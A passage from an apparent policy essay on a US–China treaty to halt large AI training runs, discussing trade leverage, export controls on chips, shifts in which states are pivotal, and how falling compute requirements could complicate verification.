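Catherine Thorbecke makes the opposing case in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. She wants safety talks kept apart from tariffs and chip access, and warns that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". Chinese officials already suspect that AI safety is another way to hold their country back, and a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster has said so. A trade threat would confirm that suspicion. She would aim for each side to see what the other fears and what it is doing about it, which is a smaller goal than a sweeping accord.

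Her advice suits talks about testing methods or an exchange of warnings. It is harder to follow in a halt treaty, which has to regulate chips. If the parties track every large shipment of AI chips and decide who may receive them, they are already negotiating about trade. They could still leave out tariffs, soybeans and rare earths. That would remove many of the favours a pivotal state might ask for, but neither government could be sure the other would keep to that in a crisis.

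Whether a threat is hold-up also depends on its timing. A new American demand backed by chip restrictions would be hold-up after activation, when China may have stopped training and admitted inspectors. Before signature, China can still refuse the treaty and keep its laboratories running.

### How positions could change before activation

A list of pivotal states drawn up when the treaty is signed could be wrong by the time a halt begins. So far, computing power has become more concentrated. According to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, the United States received 60% to 63% of new computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in early 2026. Concentration reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). Large new sites in the Gulf or South-East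 Asia would increase that number again.

Export rules can move chips in either direction. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and limited how much computing power Chinese companies could rent. If the new rule works, fewer of these countries will become pivotal. ChinaTalk suggests Chinese customers might rent in Virginia instead, which would give Washington even more control over the chips they use.

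Chinese domestic production could reduce the leverage of the states that now supply China. Huawei hopes a new design approach will let it design chips by 2031 that are as dense as those TSMC plans for 2028, without the lithography machines China can't import, according to Hindustan Times' *How Nvidia, Huang fit into US-China AI race*. A Chinese company has also begun small-scale production of an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory. If both efforts succeeded, a halt would depend less on Dutch and South Korean cooperation and more on China's. New TSMC plants in the United States would also reduce Taiwan's importance.

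Smaller training runs would have the widest effect. Scher and Thiergart warn that many data centres could work together on one run, so inspectors may have to watch sites with only about 5,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 5,000 chips would need 19 months to perform 10^26 operations. But if the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by two thirds each year, then after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about three weeks. Dozens of states that negotiators could ignore at signature might then be able to host a run that broke the halt.

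Governments can foresee some of these changes, and this affects which terms they want to leave open. A state whose position is likely to weaken, as Taiwan's may, is better off settling its terms at signature, while a state that expects to become harder to replace benefits from waiting. China could therefore prefer to leave the conditions for ending a halt open until it can make more of its own chips, and the United States could prefer to settle them while China still needs foreign memory.
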